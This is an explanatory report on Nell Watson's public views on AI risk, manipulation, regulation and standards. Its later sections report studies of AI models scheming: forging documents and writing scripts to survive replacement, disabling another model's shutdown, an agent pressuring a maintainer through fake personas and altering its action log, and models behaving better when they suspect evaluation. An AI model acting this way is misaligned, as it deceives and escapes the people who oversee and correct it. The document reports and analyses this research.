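# Nell Watson's public views on AI risk, regulation and human oversight

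## Who Nell Watson is and what she first warned about

Nell (Eleanor) Watson is an engineer from Belfast who began in machine vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from pictures, and now works on the ethics and safety of artificial intelligence. Researchers often distinguish AI ethics, which deals with unfair or opaque systems already in use, from AI safety, which deals with systems that might act against their makers' intentions. Watson helps write technical standards, advises companies, publishes books for professionals and comments often in the press. Her public statements on AI risk go back to 2014. They range from harms that already happen, such as unfair decisions by hiring software, to the risk that machines far more capable than today's could end civilisation.

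### From body measurement to standards

In 2011 Watson co-founded Poikos, a company that measured people's bodies from photographs. Its software built a three-dimensional model of a customer's body from one front and one side picture. According to *Dr. Nell (Eleanor) Watson*, a biography on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, the original plan was to give sweatshop workers more skilled work by making it possible to produce made-to-measure clothing on a mass scale. Poikos later became QuantaCorp, which BodiData acquired in 2022.

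The hard part was cutting the person out of the background. Watson told the Barefoot Innovation Podcast, a programme for people in financial services, in 2024 that her team first tried to write the rules themselves, but every version failed somewhere, fitting the head, for example, but not an arm. The team then cut people out of several hundred photographs by hand and used the results to train a deep neural network, a program with many layers of numbers that it adjusts by working through examples. After an hour or two of computing, she recalled, the system worked "flawlessly every single time". This is a founder's recollection, given without an error rate. The experience still explains a good deal about her later views, because the system had learned what a person looks like from examples rather than from rules written by the team.

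On the podcast, Watson dated the episode to around 2011 or 2012, but a May 2023 Silicon Republic profile put it at about 2014, the year of her first widely reported warning. In both versions, the result convinced her that AI would transform society, and her worry came afterwards. "Horribly biased and broken systems started emerging in recruitment and criminal justice," she told Silicon Republic. People affected by these systems could not see how they had reached their decisions, and outsiders could not easily audit them.

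On the Barefoot Innovation Podcast, Watson described a medical case that shows how this kind of error arises. Developers built a system to sort patients by risk. Like her body-measurement software, it learned from examples, in this case records of what patients had spent on care. Black Americans as a group spend less, for economic reasons, so the system wrongly inferred that they needed less care. Watson said she felt "a bit of responsibility" because her own patents had contributed to what machines could do. She said she had by then spent almost ten years working on standards, certifications and professional credentials.

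Watson does much of that work through the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional association. Volunteers in its working groups write technical standards, the best known of which is the one behind Wi-Fi. These standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires them. Watson joined the IEEE's initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016 and became vice-chair of the group responsible for IEEE 7001, a standard on how transparent such systems should be. *Eleanor “Nell” Watson*, a profile by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also lists her as chair of the transparency experts in ECPAIS, the IEEE's programme for certifying AI systems on ethical grounds. Another standard, IEEE 3152, covers labels that let people know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine online, on the phone or in a robot. Outside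 the IEEE, she helped develop an ethics exam for technology practitioners, and in 2024 she became one of the experts on the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Her first book on the subject, *Taming the Machine* (2024), covers bias, privacy, transparency and the risks of more autonomous systems. Her second, *Safer Agentic AI* (Watson and Hessami, 2026), concentrates on agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through many steps, using tools and making decisions without a person approving each one. The book is for senior professionals who have to deploy such systems and keep them under control. Her co-author, Ali Hessami, is a systems engineer who specialises in risk and safety and chairs another IEEE ethics standard, IEEE 7000.

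Watson therefore has a professional stake in several of the things she recommends. Since 2022 she has been president of the European Responsible Artificial Intelligence Office. *Earlier machines replaced labour; AI replaces thought* (Gowri S, 2025) describes it as a private consultancy that advises companies on how to implement the EU's AI Act. Stricter rules would bring such a consultancy more clients. The office is separate from the European Commission's similarly named AI Office, a public body that helps implement the Act.

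She also helps write the standards she urges others to adopt. *A Blueprint for Safe Agentic AI Adoption*, an article her publisher, Kogan Page, put out to promote the 2026 book, advises companies to work with standards bodies, names an IEEE standard still in development, and ends with a discount code. Watson describes her standards and certification work as "generally pro bono" in *Who Is Nell Watson?*, though the same page advertises her talks and consultations. All this bears on her advice about regulation and certification, but much less on her 2014 warning, which she gave when she ran a body-scanning company and had not yet joined the IEEE's initiative.

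### The 2014 talk in Malmö

On 20 August 2014 Watson spoke at The Conference, an annual gathering on technology and human behaviour in Malmö, Sweden. According to The Conference's *Machines Understanding of Humans* (2014), the premise of her session was that machines need to learn what it is like to be human before they can usefully take over heavy, boring or time-consuming work. Her talk, "Helping Computers to Understand Humans", lasted just under 17 minutes, and most of it was not about extinction.

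She began from how children learn, by recognising patterns, and asked when machines would do the same. Saul (2014), in *Robots must learn to value humans*, a report for the Independent, explained that Watson chose the bumblebee as her yardstick because bumblebees are socially aware and can find their way around. Watson tied this to a distinction from psychology between "system two" thinking, which is slow and follows rules, and "system one" thinking, which is quick and intuitive. She argued that robots had so far worked by rules, and that machines at the level of a bee would be the first with something like intuition. The reports differ on whether machines had reached that level. According to the organisers' summary in *Machines will replace humans at every level* (Watson, 2014), she thought they were "already at the stage of a bee", whereas the Independent and the Daily Mail both wrote "soon".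 The comparison is loose in any case, because a bee flies, forages, navigates and learns with about a million neurons, and no robot of 2014 came close to doing all of that.

She also predicted that households would have domestic robots and self-driving cars, and that machines would take over stockbroking, law and medical analysis. Jobs with an emotional side, such as nursing, were "safe for now, but not forever", according to SlashGear's *Futurist Warns Robots May One Day Kill Us All*, because machines would one day understand people better than people understand one another. She saw a benefit in this too, saying that machines could help people towards self-knowledge.

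She asked only at the end whether superintelligent machines, meaning machines well beyond human ability, would be friendly. Gizmodo Australia printed the longest extract. Watson said a kind intelligence is "not quite enough". She adapted the novelist Arthur C. Clarke's line that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic to say that "any sufficiently benevolent action is indistinguishable from malevolence". A truly kind machine, she said, might decide that "the kindest and best thing for humanity is to end us". She closed with a challenge to engineers, saying that perhaps the most important work of their lifetimes may be to make machines that can understand human values.

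The newspapers dropped the hedges. In the Independent and the Daily Mail, the same thought reads "The most important work of our lifetime is to ensure" that machines understand human value, followed by the line about machines "killing us out of kindness". The Daily Mail's *Robots could murder us out of KINDNESS* (2014) went furthest. It opened with "Terminator-style robots", included a picture of one, and said Watson believed droids could kill out of malice as well as kindness. It also gave the motive that people tend to remember, that a machine might get rid of everyone "to end suffering", but that wording is the paper's paraphrase rather than a quotation from Watson.

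Both papers mentioned her alongside Stephen Hawking, and the Mail added Elon Musk, who had warned about AI earlier that month. The Independent then discussed autonomous weapons, which are a different problem because a weapon that kills is doing what its makers built it to do. The amount of coverage is weak evidence of what she said, because the outlets drew on one another. Gizmodo Australia credited Wired via CNET, SlashGear credited Gizmodo, and Saul cited Wired for part of her report.

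That August, Watson replied on her own site, in *Comments on 'Robots could murder us out of kindness'*, that she had not mentioned "robot murder" as such. She wrote that even a truly benevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to handle any intellectual task a person can, might plausibly find it ethical to "end civilisation as we know it". The correction is fair about the word "murder" and about the Terminator, but it is somewhat milder than the talk, since "end us" is less ambiguous than ending civilisation "as we know it". She still lists the Daily Mail and CNET headlines in *Press & Media* among the articles that feature her.

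According to the reply, the passage came out of the Effective Altruism Summit in Berkeley, which Watson had attended a few weeks before Malmö. The summit was a meeting of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Participants discussed existential risk, particularly "Unfriendly AI", then the term for a machine whose aims conflict with human interests. People from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, which both already worked on such dangers, were there. Watson came home inspired and added the topic to the end of a talk on human-machine interaction.

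Watson wrote that many experts were "orders of magnitude more eminent" than she was, and called herself "simply a curious enthusiast" who liked explaining complicated ideas. She wanted more people to know how small the field was, and estimated that the world had perhaps 40 serious AI researchers, half a dozen of whom worked on making AI friendly. That figure is far too low for all AI researchers in 2014, and makes sense only for people who were trying to build general intelligence. Her language ranged from a "digital Second Coming" to "the devil incarnate", but she settled on the view that "Caution is helpful, panic is not."

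### Why kindness is not enough

Without the headlines, and with the gaps filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Machines will become able to judge situations for themselves, and eventually to judge and act more effectively than people.
2. Suppose their builders succeed in making such a machine kind, in the sense that it tries to do what is best for people.
3. Wanting what is best for people does not tell the machine what is best for them. It needs some account of what people value.
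4. If that account leaves out things people care about, the machine may rank a world without people above the present one. A machine that counted only suffering would do so, since where nobody lives nobody suffers.
5. A machine capable enough to act on that ranking might do so, and would regard the act as a kindness.

Watson's argument in the talk depends on the claim that kindness is not the same as understanding what people value. If it were, a benevolent machine would be a safe one. Critics of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering is what matters most in ethics, have objected for decades that it would approve of a painless end to all life. Watson applies this objection to the engineering of intelligent machines.

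Watson's phrase "a truly kind intelligence" is open to the objection that a machine that wiped out humanity would not be kind, because kindness includes finding out what others want. The objection is probably right about the word, but it weakens her warning less, because engineers cannot give a machine kindness in the full human sense. They have to give it something it can measure, such as a reduction in reported pain, and the machine then pursues that measure. The hospital system, which used spending as a measure of need, had the same defect on a small scale.

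Her proposed remedy looks weaker than her diagnosis. A machine that understands human values need not act on them, just as a con artist can understand his victim's values very well and still cheat him. In 2014 understanding seemed to be the obstacle, and Gizmodo Australia took her to mean that the machine learning of the day could not absorb the nuances of human ethics. Language models can now explain fluently why hardly anyone would want to die for their own good, but that doesn't show that a system will act on this understanding while it has a task to finish. By October 2025 Watson was telling Gowri S that the danger was "drift", in which systems pursue people's goals too efficiently and in ways nobody has approved. Her step from bumblebee to superintelligence is also thin, since the published extracts offer no argument for how quickly it would happen or how a machine would get the means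 to end anything.

Watson later used separate terms for two parts of her 2014 worry. Goal alignment means getting a system to fulfil a task as the person meant it, without harmful shortcuts or excess. Value alignment means getting a system to respect the values, preferences and boundaries of the people it affects. On the Barefoot Innovation Podcast, she explained both with the example of an AI agent planning a picnic. The agent fails at goal alignment if it plans a nine-course meal, or if it gives each guest only a wafer and a shot glass of tap water. It fails at value alignment if it orders a sensible number of ham sandwiches for a picnic at a mosque or a synagogue, because it has understood the task but ignored the guests' values. The kind machine in her Malmö warning also fails at value alignment, on the largest possible scale, because it does away with everything people wanted to keep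 along with their suffering.

In her own attempts to close this gap, Watson has returned to the method that had worked for body measurement. Since 2016, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, she has chaired EthicsNet, a community that collects examples of considerate behaviour from which machines might learn social norms. Her 2025 doctoral thesis at the University of Gloucestershire sets out a framework for adjusting an AI system to an individual user's values. Good examples are harder to find for this work than they were for photographs, where anyone could see whether a cut-out had lost an arm. Thoughtful people may disagree about what is considerate, and the answer can depend on the group, since food that suits a barbecue club may not suit a mosque.

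## Manipulation of people and deception by AI models

In May 2023 Watson told Silicon Republic that she was less worried about a "cyber 9/11" than about the "probability of being driven crazy" by AI systems that predict people's emotions and generate content to nudge them. She thought this power was potentially "a greater threat to civilisation than rogue AI systems", although rogue systems merited "very serious concern also". In 2014 she had warned about a machine that ends humanity out of kindness, but she did not compare that danger with any other, so her 2023 ranking need not be a retreat from that warning. She did not explain in 2023 whether manipulation was the greater threat because it was more likely or because it would do more damage.

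In 2025, Watson discussed deception by the models themselves. This is a separate problem because a model that misleads its own operators is not following their instructions, unlike a chatbot that a propagandist uses to mislead voters.

### Steering people's emotions

Watson said on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast in early 2024 that AI models can make a reasonable guess at a person's sexuality, politics, intelligence or character, and can tell whether that person has had a difficult day and is vulnerable. She said that "if we're lucky", someone uses this to sell us something, but a hostile state might use it to demoralise a rival society until it collapses. She called this "fifth-generational hybrid warfare" (hybrid warfare mixes military force with propaganda, sabotage and other covert pressure). She hoped for a "Geneva Convention" against it. For individuals, she recommended new forms of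 encryption that let a system learn from people's data while keeping much of it secret.

She treated deepfakes, meaning faked recordings of real people, as a related danger. She said two seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice, so a voicemail greeting might do. She mentioned thefts of $25 million by callers with cloned voices, but did not name a victim. She thought that AI would help to detect fakes, but that this would always be "an arms race", as with computer viruses, and that detectors trained on poor data may wrongly flag recordings of people of colour more often. Detecting fakes would not prevent the nudging she fears, because a well-timed message can demoralise someone even if it is entirely true.

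Experiments on persuasion support part of her account. Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When the model received basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. But Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that tailoring messages to the individual mattered much less than training a model to persuade, which made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Both teams measured changes of opinion after a conversation, which are much less severe than the despair and social collapse that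 Watson had in mind.

Evidence from real propaganda is mixed too. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, a report on two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

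The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names. One of those outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, a level it had not seen in any operation it had previously disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's judgement that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Front organisations and false bylines are old methods. Neither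 news account describes a system that reads individuals' emotions and chooses when to manipulate them, although OpenAI can only see what people do with its own products.

The two cases also show why Watson's convention against demoralising other societies would be hard to enforce, since it would need a way to establish which government was responsible. OpenAI found signs of a link between one campaign and a known Russian organisation but did not attribute it to a specific actor, and it did not identify who ran the Iranian campaign.

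### Harm that nobody intended

Watson's phrase "driven crazy" has since acquired a more literal meaning. Since 2025 the press has reported many cases of "AI psychosis", in which people develop or deepen delusions during long conversations with chatbots, without any propagandist involved. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the chatbots become sycophantic. Most users find this pleasant, but it is dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality.

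In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested eight chatbots on 16 conversations they had written, each twelve turns long, in which a user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a delusion and then to a harmful plan. Another model scored each reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it neither confirmed nor denied it, and 2 if it endorsed it. The average score was 0.91. The chatbots suggested getting help in only about a third of the turns that called for it, and they did worse when the user hinted at a plan than when the user stated it openly.

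The averages ranged from 0.26 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.34 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce the problem. No patients took part, though, so the results show how chatbots respond to a scripted delusion but not how often they make anyone ill.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, doubt that "AI psychosis" is a distinct condition. They object that the definition Au Yeung and colleagues use is so broad that it would cover an anxious person whose worry and insomnia get worse, and that the field has only anecdotes, case reports and commentaries as evidence. They do see a danger they call "existential drift", in which a person who talks to an agreeable chatbot may settle into a private reality while still feeling part of a shared one. This is closer to what Watson described in 2023 than anything in the Russian campaign,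 but it is not warfare, and the companies that train the chatbots would have to fix it, since a convention between states would do nothing about it.

None of this evidence shows anything close to a threat to civilisation, so Watson's ranking remains a judgement about the future. It has also become harder to defend since 2023, because researchers have learned more about the other risk in her comparison.

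### Models that scheme

An AI model schemes when it covertly pursues aims that its operators do not share. Watson discussed scheming in 2025 in Live Science's *The more advanced AI models get, the better they are at deceiving*, which reported on tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in the subject. One of the models was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the most extreme run, it played an AI system at a fictional company with the goal of promoting animal welfare. Company files showed that management now put profit first and planned to replace the system. The model forged a "legally binding" commitment to animal welfare, with invented approvals from regulators and shareholders. It also drafted a press release and wrote scripts meant to restore its settings after its removal.

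Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* shows that the setting was artificial. In many runs the testers told the model to achieve its goal in the long term and added "Nothing else matters." The scripts contained errors and would probably have failed even in the test environment. Weaker versions of the behaviour appeared in a few runs without this strong prompting. In those conditions the released Opus 4 schemed about half as often as the early version, but there was no significant difference under strong prompting. Apollo Research had advised Anthropic not to deploy the early version, and later wrote that it was unsure whether this advice had been overly cautious.

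Watson told Live Science that "a scheming system doesn't need to be malevolent to cause harm." In her view, an AI that reaches its goal by violating "the spirit of its instructions" becomes unreliable in ways nobody can predict. In the terms she used in 2024, this is a failure of goal alignment. Anthropic has described a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, in much the same way. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company was "fairly confident" that the model's worrying behaviour came from attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not from a hidden goal.

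Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, raised a serious objection in March 2026, when its researchers found that such behaviour stemmed largely from prompts that stressed the goal's importance. Without that language, the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation "dropped to almost nothing" (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*), and companies almost never write such prompts. Small changes of wording can matter a great deal. In one test of Google's Gemini models, described in *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, deleting a threat to wipe the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%.

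This objection applies less to other results from 2026. Kahn also reported experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz whose prompts did not stress the goal. The researchers gave seven models routine tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model, and all seven sometimes acted to prevent it. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had previously worked well with the other model. *SchemeArena* (2026) found that an explicit long-term goal alone raised scheming rates in four older models to between 74% and 81%, and that some scheming occurred with no goal or pressure in the prompt. These scenarios were also staged, but companies usually give the agents they deploy a goal, even if they never add that nothing else matters.

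### Who is responsible when an agent deceives

In July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond a simulated company and tried to get malicious code into a real piece of open-source software. It did so during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The agent gathered information on the maintainers, invented several online personas and pressured one maintainer to accept the code. When challenged, it altered the record of its actions to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 actions outside the test's scope, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The case involved both of Watson's worries, because a model was manipulating a person without a propagandist telling it to.

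Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, held people responsible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Computer scientists have long known that systems find shortcuts that meet a goal as worded but not as intended, and describing an AI as "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident. In this incident, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, some prompts were misconfigured, and no one was monitoring the test in real time with purpose-built tools.

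Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, drew a different lesson. He said agents from several developers had repeatedly taken routes that their operators had not authorised, although the companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this. He conceded that the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable. Hobbhahn has a stake in the subject because Apollo exists to study scheming, but in some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, which supports his view. Mitchell is right about who must answer for the harm, but operators still need to know how to stop an agent from doing it again.

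Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that when AISI's researchers recreated the test in simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that the setting is fake.

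### Evaluation awareness

Discussing AI testing in 2025, Watson told Live Science that as a model grows more aware of its situation, "it can begin to model not just the task, but the evaluator." She said the model can then infer what its overseers want and where their blind spots are, and shape its answers accordingly.

The evidence at the time was limited. Apollo Research had seen models notice that a file was far too small to contain another model, or that a date was implausible, and had to fix its test scenarios. But a superficial check found that models recognised the test and took this into account in their written reasoning in fewer than 1% of instances. Live Science misreported that figure as a percentage of models.

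By December 2026, AI models had become more likely to consider whether they were being evaluated. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 did so, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months.

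The 96% does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs, and it isn't comparable with Apollo's figure, which covers only cases where the model acted on its suspicion. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring this, finding awareness of a test connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

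*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. Simply telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and a false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. The results therefore depended on the model's idea of what the evaluator wanted, which supports Watson's wording rather well. However, the models did worse in the tests than in comparable real work, the opposite of what her warning would suggest.

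The second finding points to the danger she described. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheating had barely fallen, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

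Watson proposed replacing scripted tests with varied, unpredictable ones and looking for consistent behaviour and values "over time and across different contexts". She compared this to moving from a scripted play to improvisational theatre. The Fable experiment, which compared two runs of the same task, is a small example of this method. Live Science went further, calling scripted evaluations "nearly useless". That is too strong, since Apollo Research needed to run the same tests on both versions of Opus 4 to show that the released one schemed less than the early one.

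Varying the tests also has a limit, which Watson's comparison illustrates, because an actor who improvises still knows there is an audience. A model that recognises every varied test as a test could behave consistently in all of them and differently in real use. Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids this problem, but only after people have started to rely on the model.

### Awareness as a seed of personhood

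Watson also sees situational awareness as useful. Driving a car or giving medical advice requires understanding nuance, social norms and people's goals, and she told Live Science that a well-aligned system with such awareness could become a partner to humanity. She speculated that scheming, "whilst unsettling", may be "the spark of something like humanity within the machine", and that such systems were perhaps "the seed of a digital person". She hoped that this person would be intelligent and moral enough not to allow the misuse of its powers.

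She was right to hedge these remarks. A model that notices an implausible file size has some information about its circumstances, but this doesn't show that it has experiences or interests of its own, which most accounts of personhood require. Her hope that such a being would be moral is also less reassuring than it sounds. The early Claude Opus 4 was defending animal welfare when it forged its documents, and a model with strong moral convictions might likewise deceive people it believed to be in the wrong.

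## The pace of AI progress and the case for regulation and standards

Watson argues for regulation because she thinks AI is advancing faster than companies, governments and the public can adapt. In her view, rules made only after the damage is obvious come too late.

### The "Sputnik moment"

Watson compares the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the launch of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that set off the space race in 1957. On *AI Moonshot*, a mid-2024 Multiverses podcast, she said that generative AI had been developing for about ten years before ChatGPT made the public notice, so her comparison is more about attention and competition than a sudden technical leap. She said the big technology companies had been complacent, then rushed products out and let go of many of the people whose job was to raise doubts. She had told Silicon Republic in May 2023 that, with an arms race heating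 up, this was "just the worst possible time".

Watson expected the pace of AI progress to continue because more data and computing power kept producing better models, with "no apparent sign of any diminishing return". Taken literally, this is wrong, because each doubling of computing power reduces a language model's errors in predicting text by less than the one before. But small improvements in prediction have come with large gains in what models can do, which matters more for her argument. She gave the example of college physics, where she said GPT-3.5 reached the 39th percentile of human performance and GPT-4 reached the 96th a few months later.

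She also saw early that agents would come next. On the Barefoot Innovation Podcast in early 2024, the host asked whether AI might manage people's money, advise them on investments and spot hidden fees. Watson called this "very realistic" and said that machines would help people decide what to buy within "five to ten years possibly earlier". The earlier timing proved accurate. By 2026 agents had "entered the mainstream" and were automating everyday personal tasks, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). However, wide use doesn't show that an agent can protect a buyer from a seller who knows more, as the host had asked.

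Watson also predicted "virtual corporations", teams of agents that would start with cheap, inferior products and improve until they threatened human-run competitors. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that comes close to testing this. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found drinks that the staff wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked for them. A later version, with a second agent as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal it then lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The improvement fits Watson's pattern, and today's models are stronger, but a business that customers can persuade to give away its stock is not yet much of a competitor.

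Watson told Silicon Republic that governments typically make policy "in the rear-view mirror once problems become obvious", whereas a harmful AI system could spread within days or even hours. On Multiverses she put the usual delay at two years or more. The European Union's AI Act has taken much longer. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it was first proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024. After a postponement approved in June 2026, its obligations for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

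The EU AI Act only partly fits the criticism that regulation looks backward, because lawmakers did try to look ahead. Their experience shows how difficult that is. The European Commission proposed the Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. In April 2026, Watson was still arguing that governance must anticipate risks as well as respond to them, according to the summary of an interview, The AI Forecast's *Agentic AI Is Forcing a Governance Reset* (2026).

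### Slowing the technology down

If rules cannot keep up, another option is to slow AI development. Watson was among the first to sign *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.

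In *Statement on the Open Letter on AI*, Watson said that a break would let researchers and the public catch up and allow time to develop auditing tools. She thought it would also help businesses, because new releases kept making their AI projects obsolete. She wrote mostly about a break in releasing new capabilities, whereas the letter asked for a pause in training. If only releases were paused, a laboratory could train in private for six months and release everything on the day the pause ended.

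Watson used stronger language than the letter. She wrote that the present course would "likely end civilization as we know it", and that it seemed reasonable to coordinate globally "to hit the brakes hard". She also acknowledged that restricting technology can do harm, citing activists who had held back nuclear power, which she considers clean and safe, and Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop that could prevent blindness and death from malnutrition.

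She also doubted that a moratorium would work, because less scrupulous developers would ignore it and independent engineers were already building systems such as Alpaca, a small language model that cost a few hundred dollars to train. She hoped that a strong taboo might help, since irresponsible developers could lose access to cloud computing, and she pointed to treaties on nuclear tests, acid rain and the ozone layer as precedents. Her Alpaca example is a weaker objection than she thought, because Alpaca was cheap only because Meta had already trained the large model underneath it. A halt to training giant models would deprive hobbyists of stronger models to adapt, though they could still adapt existing ones.

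In 2024 Watson told Multiverses that "in an ideal world" people would "put the brakes on a little bit", but that a moratorium was probably unrealistic because developers could promise to stop and continue in secret. This is much milder than "hit the brakes hard", but her position hardly changed, since she had already doubted in 2023 that a pause could be enforced.

Others have since proposed going further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Watson's position on either proposal is undocumented.

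Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who campaigns against superintelligence, told the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons that the most important thing is to "fully arrest" its development, nationally and internationally, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He would turn to rules for dual-use technologies, which have both harmless and dangerous applications, only after that.

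Leahy was not answering Watson, but his order of priorities is hard to reconcile with hers. Standards and audits work only if somebody can inspect a system and have it changed before it does serious harm. If a superintelligent system could deceive its inspectors, a certificate would be worthless, and the only safe rule would be a ban on building it. Current models show awareness of being tested, which gives this argument some support. Watson's best reply is that a ban may drive research underground. A ban would also need standards for deciding which systems count as superintelligent.

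### How rules reduce risk, and how they may raise it

Watson set out her view of regulation most fully in a short essay, *Regulatory Challenges to Catastrophic AI Risk*. The available copies are undated reposts from her blog. She probably wrote the essay in 2021 or 2022, because she treats GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as recent advances, cites sources from 2021 and does not mention ChatGPT.

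Watson thinks rules can reduce risk in three ways. They set standards, which improve accountability and record-keeping. Insurance, security testing and crisis management, which she groups with liability, limit smaller disasters and may provide "survivable early warnings" of a larger one. Safety research also accumulates, especially once it becomes a funded discipline where people can make a career.

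Insurance is poorly suited to the most catastrophic risks, which Watson partly concedes by applying it only to "less-catastrophic" ones. Insurers set prices using past claims, and nobody could collect on a policy after civilisation had ended. The point about research is sound, but she doesn't explain how regulation would bring it about.

Her list of factors that raise risk is longer, with nine entries, but several are better read as reasons to regulate than as effects of regulation. Cheap military drones, AI-assisted hacking, personalised propaganda and the race to build larger models would all exist without any rules, and she partly blames the danger from hacking on a lack of international rules. Another entry, perverse incentives, covers organisations whose staff behave irrationally because of money, moral panic or fear of political trouble. Badly designed rules could make this worse.

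Her most direct warning is that strict rules may push research underground or into "flag of convenience" jurisdictions, a term for countries with lax requirements where foreign shipowners register their ships. On Multiverses she predicted a "cyber Liberia or Panama", where AI companies would register while operating all over the world. A company may also stay where it is and evade the rules by only appearing to comply. Her example is the vehicle emissions scandal, in which software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official tests and reduced emissions while they lasted. An AI model that behaves better when it recognises a test would pose much the same problem for a regulator.

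The flag-of-convenience problem has partial remedies. The EU's AI Act covers companies wherever they are based if they place their systems on the EU market or people in the EU use the output. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose that an international body certify whole jurisdictions, backed by import and export controls. A country with lax rules would then lose trade, so companies would have much less reason to base themselves there. Both remedies depend on the large economies taking part, and software crosses borders more easily than ships do.

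Watson's second warning is about inflexible rules. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles restricted German artillery but not rockets, so the German army developed rockets. On Multiverses, she traced intercontinental missiles and the space race to this omission. The story illustrates a real problem, but she overstates the omission's importance, since American and Soviet engineers were working on rockets in the same period without such a restriction.

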